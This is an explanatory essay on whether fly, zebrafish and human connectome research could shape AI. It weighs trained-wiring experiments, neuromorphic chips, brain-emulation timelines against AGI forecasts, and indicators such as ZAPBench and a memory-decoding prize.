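The comparison with conventional AI is much weaker than the comparison with rewired networks. Cho and colleagues trained only one conventional network, with 5,058 units all connected to one another and about as many weights as the fly-wired network. It scored 8.7 per cent on the language task, well below chance. This can happen if a network prefers the same description whatever the scene, since it then fails every item. Beating a baseline that learned so little doesn't show that the fly's wiring is better than a good conventional design, because the baseline may have needed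 different training settings.

Both tasks are also trivial for today's language models, and a pocket calculator can do the addition. The rewired networks came closer on addition than their score suggests, since their wrong answers were off by only about 1.3 on average. Problems that required carrying a digit were no harder than the others for either kind of network, so the networks seem to have learned to estimate a quantity, more or less precisely, rather than the method taught in school. On the language task, the real wiring did fairly well when two descriptions differed in how long an event lasted (59 per cent) but almost always failed when they differed in its speed (4 per cent).

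### Why other tests found little or no advantage

FlyGM, the walking controller built on FlyWire, also did better than its rewired control, but several other studies found no such benefit. In one of these, by Dhiman, the fly's visual wiring lost its apparent advantage, but the training was very short and the rewiring light. The result therefore doesn't contradict that of Cho and colleagues, who trained every connection separately until the network had learned the task, and whose rewiring left only 0.6 per cent of the original connections.

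In *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks*, Pircher and colleagues (2021) trained a network with the wiring of a male worm to recognise handwritten digits. It reached about 93 per cent accuracy, but a random network with the same number of neurons did just as well. They also tried a coarse map of connections between human brain regions and found no advantage over random wiring. They suggest that almost any structure can solve these problems if the network is large enough. That is plausible for easy tasks, so a test can reveal a benefit of wiring only if the task is hard enough for some networks to fail.

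Other researchers have used the fly's connectome as a reservoir, training only its output, and the benefit has mostly been robustness. McAllister, Houghton and colleagues tested reservoirs with fly wiring on eight cognitive tasks in *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (2026). Raw performance was generally similar to that of random networks, according to Cho and colleagues' summary. But the fly networks held up better when neurons were lost or settings were badly chosen.

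McAllister and colleagues then found that the fly networks had more neurons that connect to themselves, and that these extra self-connections were enough to account for the added robustness. Self-connections can't explain the result of Cho and colleagues, whose network has only 101 of them and whose controls kept them all.

Reservoirs can also overfit, learning the quirks of their training data instead of the general pattern. The European Space Agency reports that fly wiring resists this significantly better than randomised wiring, especially where overfitting is already a problem. *The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction* combines the fly's connections with random strengths, and random connections with the fly's strengths, to tell whether a benefit comes from which neurons connect or from how strong the connections are. Wang (2026), in *FLYNN*, also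 emphasises robustness, in a robot navigation system with the topology of a fly's brain.

A study of vision suggests why the fly's wiring might suit a fly but still be a poor guide for engineers. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, 2026) attached a model eye to the fly's connectome and trained the strengths of its existing connections. The network learned to tell circles from stars with 64 per cent accuracy. When they rewired it freely, accuracy rose to 70 per cent. The real wiring outperformed only the controls that kept the fly's connection lengths.

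Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient, given that long fibres take energy to maintain and are hard to grow. But when they removed connections from random networks until the total length of wiring matched the fly's, these networks still outperformed the real wiring, with fewer but longer connections. The fly's advantage therefore depends on keeping connections short, not just on limiting the total length of wiring.

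The time allowed for each answer probably explains much of the difference from Cho and colleagues' result. Correig-Fraga and colleagues let signals travel for only three steps, so long-range connections helped a lot by spreading activity through the whole brain almost at once. Cho and colleagues allowed 64 steps for addition, enough for signals to reach everywhere in either network. Chip designers also have to consider the time and energy needed to move data, but the distance between two units in an artificial network is unrelated to the distance between two cells in a fly's head.

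### A vision network with some ideas from the fly

Engineers can also take a few principles from a connectome and leave the rest. Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*, did this with FlyVision. The network begins with two channels, one for places that are brighter than their surroundings and one for places that are darker:

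ON = max(0, x − s),  OFF = max(0, s − x)

where *x* is the brightness at a point and *s* is the average around it. Later stages send signals round in loops and let groups of units influence one another.

Li and colleagues compared it with ResNet18, a standard network from 2015, on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 photo categories. I added MobileNetV2, which Google designed for phones in 2018.

| Network | Parameters | Operations per image | Accuracy |
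|---|---|---|---|
| FlyVision Large | 3.7 million | 14.8 billion | 66.3% |
| ResNet18 | 11.7 million | 3.6 billion | 69.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | 0.6 billion | about 72% |

FlyVision needs a third as many parameters as ResNet18 but four times as much computation, because it passes signals through the same connections repeatedly. MobileNetV2 is as small as FlyVision, more accurate, and needs about a twenty-fifth as much computation. The training methods differed, so the accuracy gap is only a rough guide, but the computation gap is too large for that difference to matter.

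FlyVision did better on chest X-rays. A smaller version reached 92.6 per cent accuracy against ResNet18's 91.6, with an eighth of the parameters and about a third of the computation. The difference in accuracy is 33 of the 3,175 test images.

These results don't show that FlyVision owes its performance to the fly. Physiologists have known about ON and OFF cells since the 1930s, and networks with loops are almost as old as AI. Li and colleagues write that their results motivate tests that remove or alter one component at a time. Without those tests, nobody can tell whether FlyVision's performance depends on its fly-like features or on the ordinary convolutions it also contains.

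### The fly brain on a neuromorphic chip

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain in hardware. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, stores each connection next to the circuits that use it, and its neurons compute only when a spike arrives. Intel claims that this design, which is not based on connectomes, improves energy use and performance by orders of magnitude.

The fly's connectome has nevertheless become a good test for such chips. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran the whole FlyWire network of 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on 12 chips. The simulation was orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, and its advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. This fits the way the chips work, since they do almost no processing for silent neurons.

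Storage is a bigger problem. The fly's brain took 12 chips, mainly because each chip has limited memory for the connections going into and out of each neuron. Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, has 1,152 of these chips and room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about a million neurons and 111 million synapses per chip. By those figures, a single chip could hold the fly's brain twice over.

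Storage also limits the simulation of a human brain. An H100 holds about 45 times as many synapses as a Loihi 2 chip, so a brain that fits on 34,000 H100s would need 1.5 million Loihi 2 chips, even with perfect packing. If the chips were packed no better than they were for the fly, it would need about 41 million. Loihi 2 chips could run such a simulation quickly and with little energy per spike, but someone would first have to build that many.

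The same limit keeps neuromorphic chips out of mainstream AI. A server with eight H100s can hold 640 billion one-byte weights, five times the number of connections in all of Hala Point. Transformers also suit ordinary AI chips well, because most of their units stay active, which leaves few silent neurons for a neuromorphic chip to skip, and because a processor can load a weight once and use it for many users' requests.

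Neuromorphic chips look more promising for small, low-power devices. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Loihi 2, and reported up to three times the speed and half the energy use of a transformer on a small graphics processor. That model is hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones. In 2026 no leading AI company trains its main models or runs them for customers on neuromorphic hardware.

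### What a convincing transfer would look like

Most of these studies compare a fly's wiring with a scrambled version of it, which is the right comparison for a biologist who wants to know what the wiring does. But an AI developer needs to know whether anything in the connectome improves the best available network, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

A convincing test would start with one specific feature, such as the fly's reciprocal connections or the way a certain circuit combines its inputs. Researchers would add it to a strong current model and give the original model the same computing power and equally careful tuning. They would then remove the feature to check whether the improvement disappears.

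They would also have to repeat the test at several network sizes, because many changes that help small networks do not help large ones. Suppose a fly-inspired feature lets a model reach the same performance with 20 per cent less computation. If that saving holds when the researchers train models with 100 times and 10,000 times as much computation, every major developer will want the feature, but if it falls to 8 per cent and then to 1 per cent, the feature is of no use for the models that matter most to forecasts. The trained-connectome studies above each used a single small size, except FlyVision, which used a few.

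The feature could be a simple one that isn't unique to flies, such as reciprocity, where two neurons each connect to the other. If a control that preserves reciprocity closed the gap that Cho and colleagues found, biologists would learn that the rest of the fly's wiring didn't matter for those tasks. That would be the better outcome for engineers, because adding reciprocal connections to a large model is much easier than building one around 25.6 million connections copied from a fly.

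## Whether emulation or brain-derived AI could arrive before scaled machine learning

Connectomes have not yet contributed anything important to a leading AI system, but researchers could still emulate a human brain, or learn enough about how brains work to build brain-derived AI. Either would have to happen before scaled machine learning reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, to come first. Forecasts of AGI within five to ten years are now common, while even optimistic plans for emulating a human brain run to the late 2040s, so emulation is very unlikely to win that race. Brain-derived AI has slightly better odds, because it might need only one discovery, and the timing of discoveries is unpredictable.

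### When emulation might arrive

The most explicit forecast is twelve years old. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) listed the requirements for a human emulation and guessed a range for each. He then drew 100,000 random combinations of values from these ranges and recorded when the last requirement was met in each.

| Input | Sandberg's assumption |
|---|---|
| Level of detail needed | Most likely a detailed electrical model of each neuron |
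| Budget for computers | $1 million to $1 billion |
| Computing power per dollar | Follows past trends, then levels off |
| Start of serious work on brain-scale scanning | Any time from 2014 to 2044, all equally likely |
| Time from then to a working scanner | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time from then to enough neuroscience | Much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

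Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 per cent had it before 2040. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became powerful enough.

These numbers are sensitive to Sandberg's assumptions. When he used a different record of past computing prices, the share of scenarios that never reached emulation rose from 20 to 51 per cent. Among the scenarios that did reach it, the share that did so before 2040 also rose, to 10 per cent. He describes the model as mostly a way of combining his own guesses.

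We can now check two of those guesses. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of his scenarios, but AI companies already own clusters large enough for a moderately detailed human emulation. That should move the forecast earlier. But nobody has started serious work on scanning at the scale of a human brain, and the average start date in the model was 2029. If we keep only the start dates that are still possible, from 2027 to 2044, the average becomes 2035, which delays scanning and neuroscience by about six years. The two corrections have opposite effects, so there is no strong reason to move the median far from 2064.

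Schons gives a more recent set of estimates, which he calls optimistic. Each depends on success at the stage before.

| Emulation | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | 2029–2034 | about $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars |

His estimates are very uncertain. The mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, so it might not arrive until the late 2090s. His cost estimate for the human emulation is also hard to reconcile with his estimate of about $100 billion for the first human connectome, because an emulation requires a connectome and so can't cost less than one unless mapping becomes much cheaper in the meantime.

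Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because modellers will have to combine data from many animals or people. The result will be a working emulation of a human brain, but not a copy of any particular person's. That would be enough for an AI, though it would disappoint people who hope to upload themselves.

Some people have been far more optimistic. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a talk by Robert McIntyre of Nectome about uploading a human brain within five years. He thought that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million, a thousandth of what Schons now expects the first human map to cost. His five-year period ends in May 2028, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet.

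### Setting the dates beside AI timelines

A rough calculation shows how these dates compare with AI forecasts. Suppose machine learning has an 80 per cent chance of reaching AGI before 2040, with the rest spread over later dates. These figures are illustrative, but not extreme among people who expect AGI within ten years. Sandberg's results then give the chance that emulation arrives first.

| Machine learning reaches AGI | Assumed chance | Emulation exists at start of period | Emulation exists by end of period |
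|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 80% | 0% | 2.4% |
| 2040–2053 | 10% | 2.4% | 25% |
| 2053–2064 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| After 2064, or never | 5% | 50% | 100% |

Multiplying the assumed chances by the third column and adding the results gives a lower bound of 4 per cent for emulation coming first. Doing the same with the last column gives an upper bound of 12 per cent. Nearly all of this probability comes from the last three rows, where AI arrives late.

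The result therefore depends much more on when AGI is expected than on when emulation is. If the chance of AGI before 2040 were 50 per cent instead of 80, with 25, 10 and 15 per cent in the later rows, the range would rise to between 11 and 27 per cent. Doubling the chance of an emulation before 2040 would add only a couple of percentage points to the original upper bound.

Both ranges are too high because they are based on the assumptions that emulation is possible and that someone pays for it. They also leave out the possibility that people working on an emulation learn enough to build AI without finishing the emulation.

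### The ordering argument

Randal Koene, who coined the term "whole brain emulation", used to stress that researchers need to understand only the brain's basic mechanisms, and that scanning enough detail and putting the mechanisms together should produce a working brain. On the podcast *Brain Inspired*, he called that view "a bit naïve". Researchers also have to collect the right data, convert it into the right parameters, choose the right kind of model, and test each step. To find out whether a simulated hippocampus works, they need to know how a human hippocampus works. Koene still thinks they can copy a particular person without understanding what makes that person unique.

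Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, agrees that researchers must first understand the brain, and he expects that understanding to lead to AI before emulation. Once researchers understand how the brain learns, they can write the same method as an ordinary program and engineer substitutes for any parts they haven't worked out. Emulation allows less freedom to substitute parts and also requires the connections of an actual brain. Brain-derived AI should therefore be easier at any given level of understanding.

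His examples show why building up from neurons is so hard. When a mother rat suckles her young, a group of neurons releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes, which makes her milk flow. The neurons act together even though no synapses or electrical junctions link them. Researchers worked on this for decades before a 2008 model reproduced the pulses. In that model, the neurons release chemicals from their input branches, which standard models treat only as receivers. A programmer who needed only the function could write "release a pulse every few minutes during suckling" without modelling the neurons.

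In another example, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future. In the part of the brain that handles taste, a new flavour starts two chemical changes within about half an hour, one lasting roughly three hours and the other roughly eight. An experimenter who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds would get results that made no sense and wouldn't know what was missing.

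The economist Robin Hanson defends the opposite view in *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes at length. Evolution shaped brains to process signals reliably, so Hanson expects those signals to be well insulated from the rest of a cell's chemistry. Artificial ears and eyes already work because engineers could identify the relevant signals and ignore everything else. If the brain's processing is just the combined processing of its cells, anyone who can emulate each cell can emulate the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom take a similar position in their roadmap, which has a section called "Little need for whole-system understanding".

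Hanson's argument is mainly about whether emulation is possible. He expects people to understand brain cells well enough for emulation "within a millennium at the most", which leaves plenty of time for AI to come first even if he is right.

Work on the fly gives each side some support. Shiu and colleagues correctly predicted much of the feeding circuit's behaviour without a theory of how flies think, as Hanson would expect. But when the Kenyon cells in such models fired nonstop, modellers recognised the fault only because earlier experiments had shown how few of these cells should respond to a smell. They needed to know what the circuit does, as Koene would predict, though not how it works.

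The ordering argument depends heavily on whether recordings can replace understanding. They often can in a fly, but nobody can record more than a tiny fraction of the neurons in a human brain, so researchers emulating one would have to rely much more on theory to tell whether a model is working. The argument is therefore weakest for small animals and strongest for the case that matters for AI, which is humans.

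An older objection is that knowing how neurons work doesn't tell anyone how to build a mind, just as knowing how transistors work doesn't tell anyone how to write AI software. The objection is fair for single neurons, but people building an emulation would also have a working example of how neurons fit together, and they would get simpler parts of the brain running before the whole.

### Could mapping outrun understanding?

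Brain-derived AI and emulation could arrive closer together if scanning advanced much faster than neuroscience. If several human connectomes had been mapped before anyone understood the cortex, working out how it functions would make both possible, and emulation might soon follow brain-derived AI. Byrnes favours mapping a human brain partly for this reason.

Emulation would probably arrive after brain-derived AI. Emulation researchers might discover that their scans had left out something essential, and because scanning destroys the brain, they would have to scan another one. The natural way to run the brain's methods on a chip might also be very different from the way neurons run them. This wouldn't be a problem for AI developers, but emulation researchers would have to translate a lifetime of stored memories into the new format.

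Even if emulation came first, Byrnes expects its lead to last a couple of years at most. Anyone who built an emulation by understanding the brain could extract the learning method and modify it, and he doubts that a project could keep such knowledge secret for long.

Other researchers want to avoid the problem by skipping the neuroscience. At the 2023 workshop, a group working on "lo-fi" uploads proposed to fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, record everything a mouse does, and train an artificial network to control a simulated mouse the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. This might produce a convincing mouse, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, with the same weakness as a language model trained on a diary. It would also be scaled machine learning with an unusually expensive dataset. If large networks can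 reach AGI by imitation, developers can reach it sooner with text and video.

### Drives and rewards as a target

According to Byrnes, a connectome would reveal more about some parts of the brain than others. He thinks the cortex and a few other large regions run general learning methods, so a map of them would mostly record what the animal has learned and give only indirect evidence of how it learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits for hunger, fear, social behaviour and other drives. These circuits develop in much the same way in every animal, so their wiring should explain more.

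This fits the evidence from flies, where models built from wiring do well on innate reactions such as feeding and poorly on the random connections of the smell-learning centre. But a perfect map of synapses would have missed how the oxytocin neurons in Byrnes's own example coordinate, and those neurons are in the hypothalamus. A useful map of the brain's drives would therefore have to show neuropeptides and their receptors, which expansion microscopy might eventually do.

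Byrnes wants researchers to understand these drives before they understand the cortex. If they learn to copy the brain's learning method first, people could build powerful AI without knowing how to give it anything like compassion. Most neuroscientists interested in AI study the learning regions rather than the drives.

Connectomes matter less for AI forecasts because the brain's learning method, which might make AI more capable, is the hardest part to infer from wiring. The circuits that are easiest to read from a map would mainly help people choose an AI's goals.

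### How much does brain research speed up AI?

Projects aimed specifically at emulation probably receive a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI research and development receives $100–200 billion. Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) lists a $1 million prize for lo-fi emulation and $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that could make AI safer. At the 2023 workshop, the winning projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

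If a funder added $100 million, the effect on AI would depend on how much AI progress comes from neuroscience, and on how much relevant neuroscience the money buys. A reasonable guess for the first is 3 per cent, given how little recent AI owes to the brain. Research on how brains compute costs $1–2 billion a year worldwide, so $100 million buys about 7 per cent of a year's work:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

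A one-off grant would bring AGI forward by less than a day. This estimate is the same whether AGI is five or twenty years away, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but makes the grant a smaller part of total funding. If the funder spent $100 million every year, AGI would arrive 0.8 days sooner for each year until then. More extreme guesses for the two shares give between 0.2 and 4 days.

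Steady progress may be the wrong picture, however. Perhaps machine learning lacks one important idea, and neuroscience has a 20 per cent chance per decade of finding it. If the idea brought AGI forward by five years, the average gain would be one year per decade, or 10 per cent:

0.10 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 2.6 days

The average combines a small chance of a breakthrough with a large chance of no effect. The grant pays for about 0.7 per cent of a decade's research, so it has roughly a 1 in 700 chance of producing the breakthrough. The chance is smaller if AGI is only a few years away, because researchers would have to make the discovery and AI developers would have to use it in that time.

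Some people who worry about AI think that estimates like these miss the danger. They argue that anyone who gets close to emulating a human brain must first learn to reproduce its most powerful parts, and that other companies would put those parts into AI long before the emulation was finished. The lack of past transfer from neuroscience to AI doesn't reassure them, because neuroscience hasn't yet come close to explaining intelligence. They think solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem could be worse than solving none of it.

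Most neuroscience isn't looking for the brain's learning method, so a project that is looking for it should be more likely to speed up AI than average neuroscience research. But for $100 million to bring AGI forward by a year, each dollar would have to be about 140 times as effective as in the breakthrough calculation.

A $30 billion project, large enough to finish a human emulation, would fund as much relevant neuroscience as the world now funds in 20 years. By the same simple arithmetic, it would bring AGI forward by about seven months if neuroscience contributes 3 per cent of AI progress, and by two years if it contributes 10 per cent, though returns would diminish as spending grew. Both sides can still be right, because a small project barely affects AI timelines while one with a serious chance of success could affect them a good deal.

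Researchers who met for two days after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, gave humanity only about a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if any other kind of AI came before emulation. They still advised against accelerating emulation technology. Their deciding reason was that acceleration would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner. According to the report on the 2023 workshop, there was still no consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would help AI capabilities more than safety.

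Investors are also funding more direct attempts to build brain-derived AI. The company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, probably more than ten times what all emulation projects receive in a year. It is collecting brain data to look for what one of its neuroscientists calls the brain's "core algorithm". If brain-derived AI arrives, it seems more likely to come from a company that set out to build it than from an emulation project.

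### What AGI would do for emulation

If machine learning reaches AGI first, the AI could speed up brain mapping and emulation by tracing neurons, correcting maps, designing experiments and writing better simulations. These tasks now take up much of the time and money in brain mapping.

Schons doubts that such gains would multiply through the whole process, because emulation depends on physical work with tissue. An example shows why he may be right. Suppose a project would take 20 years, and AI makes 70 per cent of the work ten times faster but can't speed up the rest. The accelerated work shrinks from 14 years to 1.4, but the rest still takes six, so the project takes 7.4 years and runs less than three times as fast.

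Much of the physical work has to happen in order:

1. Researchers measure how neurons change with experience. Each batch of cells takes one to three months to mature.
2. They emulate at least one mouse and check that it behaves and learns like a mouse. Otherwise they might scan a person and find that they had recorded the wrong things.
3. They preserve, cut, expand and photograph a human brain, in about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. The chemistry alone takes several weeks.

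With unlimited AI help, this would take at least six months, even if every step worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion. A year or more is much more realistic.

Even a year may be too optimistic because of the number of microscopes needed. Scanning a human brain in a year would take roughly 16,000, assuming engineers can combine the speed of the fastest light microscopes with the resolution of the best expansion methods. A three-month scan would take 64,000. Factories now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The microscopes are fairly simple, and AGI could help expand production, but factories and supply chains take time to grow.

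Whatever the delay, an emulation would at first be an extremely expensive worker. A human brain's synapses take up so much memory that running one would require about 20,000 H100 chips, if modellers can safely leave out many of the weakest synapses. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

Depending on how many synapses the modellers can drop and how much memory learning requires, the cost could be anywhere from $20,000 to $80,000.

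Running the emulation faster would reduce the cost of its work, but the chips limit how fast it can run. The simulation has to update every neuron 10,000 times for each second of brain time, which leaves 100 microseconds per update at normal speed. Each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs around 11 microseconds to do the arithmetic for each update. Ten times normal speed would allow only 10 microseconds, which is too short. Five times normal speed may be possible, since it would allow 20 microseconds, leaving 9 for the chips to exchange signals.

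At that speed, an hour of the emulated person's work would cost $8,000, which is 40 times a senior professional's rate of $200. At normal speed, it would cost 200 times the professional's rate. If computing costs halved every two years, the emulation would match that rate after 11 to 15 years, depending on its speed.

An emulation would find it much harder to compete with AI. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy. If AGI already exists, nobody would use an emulation for ordinary intellectual work. Its value would come from being human, for example to people who want to preserve a particular mind or study human values directly.

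Sandberg's model includes scenarios in which emulations are cheap from the start, because computing power keeps growing for decades while neuroscience catches up. In the most extreme cases, a million dollars could run more than 10<sup>16</sup> emulations at once, compared with one emulation for 25 hours at today's prices. Emulation could cause a sudden economic change if it arrived late enough, but AI development would also have benefited from those decades of cheaper computing.

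### What would have to be true for brains to win

Emulation or brain-derived AI could arrive first only if scaling stalled short of AGI. AI researchers would also have to fail to overcome the stall with their own ideas, and they have far more money and people than neuroscience does.

Brain-derived AI would then arrive first only if brain research could find the missing idea before machine learning research does. A connectome would help only if the idea shows up in the brain's wiring. If the idea is a rule for how synapses change, researchers would learn more by studying plasticity in living tissue.

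Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that scaling stalls for a long time and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance that neuroscience supplies the missing idea before AI researchers find it. The chance that brain-derived AI arrives first is then 0.15 × 0.25, or about 4 per cent. If connectomes are essential to a third of those discoveries, the chance that it arrives first because of them is just over 1 per cent. Other people will choose different numbers, but the result is large only if a lasting stall is likely.

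Emulation needs almost the opposite conditions from brain-derived AI. If the idea missing from machine learning is easy to see in the brain, someone will use it to build AI before the emulation is ready. Emulation arrives first only if the brain's methods remain unexplained for decades and researchers still manage to copy them accurately. That seems implausible, because researchers would need some understanding of those methods to check the copy.

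The field also needs far more money. Spending $40 billion over 20 years would mean $2 billion a year, perhaps a hundred times what the field receives now. That is only 1 or 2 per cent of current spending on AI research, so the money exists. If AI progress stalled, some investors might fund brain research instead, or they might lose interest in the whole subject.

A ban on advanced AI could give emulation time to arrive first, as a stall could, but only if the ban lasted. A ban with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving for 20 years, roughly the length of Schons's optimistic timetable. Governments would also have to prohibit brain-derived AI while allowing the research most likely to produce it.

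## Indicators worth tracking and how far each should move a forecast

News about brain maps now arrives every few weeks, and most of it should hardly change an AI forecast. The size of the change should depend on how much more likely the news would be if connectomes were about to inform AI than if they were not. Even an impressive video or finished map is weak evidence if it would have appeared either way.

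### Likelihood ratios

A forecaster first needs a definite claim. Suppose the claim is that within ten years, something learned from a connectome will make an important difference to a leading AI model. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows how evidence should change the forecast:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19. The probabilities in the next two examples are illustrative.

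Another "uploaded animal" video is likely in the next year whether or not the claim is true, because hobbyists can make one from public data. Say the chance is 90 per cent if the claim is true and 80 per cent if it is false. The ratio is about 1.1, and a forecast of 5 per cent barely moves:

1/19 × 90/80 ≈ 0.059, or 5.6 per cent

Now suppose a company adopts a connectome-derived method in a leading AI model after comparing it fairly with well-tuned alternatives. Say this has a 30 per cent chance of happening within three years if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the chance is 1 per cent, because a company might adopt a method that turns out not to matter much. The ratio is 30:

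1/19 × 30/1 ≈ 1.58, or 61 per cent

| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | 5% becomes | 5% becomes, if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another "uploaded animal" video within a year | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Connectome-derived method in a leading model within three years | 30% | 1% | 30 | 61% | 3.6% |

On these numbers, a year without any such video would be bigger news than another video.

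Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio for each video is valid only if each video adds information the others don't. Doing this for ten videos would raise the forecast from 5 to 15 per cent. But most of the September 2026 demonstrations followed the release of one map, so those after the first added almost no information.

### Leading and lagging indicators

The adoption of a connectome-derived method would be very strong evidence, but it is a lagging indicator that would arrive when the question was nearly settled. With a 5 per cent forecast, the chance of seeing it within three years is only about 2.5 per cent, so a forecaster who waits for it will probably learn very little in that time.

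Early indicators should move a forecast less than later ones, because later steps can still fail. Suppose a mouse connectome can help AI only if someone finishes the map (50 per cent), researchers find a new principle in it (20 per cent) and the principle still helps in very large models (50 per cent). The chance of all three is 5 per cent. Finishing the map would raise it to 10 per cent, and finding a principle would then raise it to 50 per cent.

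The more strongly a forecaster expected an event, the less it can raise their other forecasts. The event can multiply the probability of another forecast by at most 1 divided by the probability the forecaster had given the event. If someone was 90 per cent sure that a finished zebrafish connectome would appear by the end of 2028, its appearance can raise any of their other forecasts by at most a ninth, and they would learn more from a long delay.

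### ZAPBench: predicting a fish's brain activity

Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation among the main problems facing brain emulation. The closest thing to a public scoreboard is *ZAPBench*, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark. To build it, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a young zebrafish about once a second for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene. A model receives either the last 4 readings or the last 256, which cover roughly four minutes, and must predict the next 32 for every neuron. The benchmark leaves one kind of scene out of training to test how well models predict responses to something new.

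The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded activity. A low error is easy to misread. If 98 of 100 neurons are silent and two are active at a level of 0.5, a model that predicts silence everywhere has an error of only 0.01, although it is wrong about both active neurons. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore compare models with simple guesses, such as each neuron's usual response at that point in the visual sequence. When the models had 4 readings to work from, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat that guess at the last of the 32 steps.

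Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, gives 0.0182 as the lowest error of any human-designed model when predicting a single step ahead. That model works directly on the microscope video and took 36 hours to train on 16 AI chips. The best result overall is 0.0176, about 3 per cent lower, from software that an AI system wrote. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes how Google's system used a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping the versions that scored well. The system's models train in under two hours on one older chip. A second model from the same system beat all the human-designed ones at predicting further ahead.

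A falling error on ZAPBench is poor evidence that brain research is about to help AI. So far the error has fallen because AI has become good at writing prediction software. Nobody knows how much further it can fall, since brain activity is partly random and even a perfect model would make some errors.

### Does adding the wiring help?

None of these models used the fish's connectome, because it wasn't ready. Google also tested a more biological model, which simulates each neuron's electrical behaviour separately and uses a learned correction in place of synapses, but it did not beat the video model.

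The missing map is being made from the same fish. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) reports that the team can now look up both the activity and the connections of most of the fish's neurons. Janelia, a research campus working on the map with Harvard and Google, puts the total at about 140,000 neurons on its project page, *Fish Fire&Wire*. By that count, the ZAPBench recording covers about half the brain, well short of the 80 per cent usually given for zebrafish.

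Outside researchers can already request unfinished versions of the map, but they must agree not to submit papers or preprints based on it before 1 December 2027. So until then, a lack of outside papers showing that wiring helps is almost no evidence that it doesn't.

The best clue so far comes from *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026), which used a simulated zebrafish with a fully known circuit of 36 units. An AI system searched for models that predict the circuit's activity under three kinds of visual motion, and the researchers then tested the models on a fourth. Without information about the wiring, the search found models that were extremely accurate on the familiar kinds of motion but failed on the new one. When the researchers told the system which units connect, it found models that handled the new motion too. These models also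 recovered the sign and approximate strength of the connections, which the system had not been given.

Lueckmann and colleagues also tested the true circuit without its visual input. It predicted activity less accurately than a simple average of recent readings, because its own activity faded while the simulated fish was still watching moving stripes. A benchmark that supplies only past activity can therefore rank a correct model of the brain below a simple average. The researchers recommend giving models the sensory input and the wiring, and testing them on unfamiliar conditions.

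A real fish's connectome could help much less, because the simulated wiring was free of errors, every unit's activity was visible, and no chemicals drifted between neurons. Still, the result suggests tracking the ZAPBench error on the held-out condition, with and without the real wiring.

### Decoding a memory from a preserved brain

A more demanding test is to read a memory from a dead brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) set out the Aspirational Neuroscience Prize for work that shows how brains physically store memories. Its example of a simple but non-trivial memory was a mouse's learned fear of a sound. The foundation said there was compelling but nowhere near sufficient evidence that a map of connections and synapse sizes captures such memories, and it pointed to possible exceptions.

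The $100,000 grand prize will go to the first team to decode a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. Nobody had won it as of December 2025, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). Four papers received $25,000 each in November 2025 for progress towards it. The organisers hope for a winner within a few years.

The organisers have yet to settle what counts. The panel in The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* included mapping specialists from Google, the Allen Institute and E11 Bio. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, the panel asked where to draw the line for "non-trivial" and whether a team must also reconstruct the circuit the animal itself uses to read the memory. The organisers are now writing example studies to make the target clearer.

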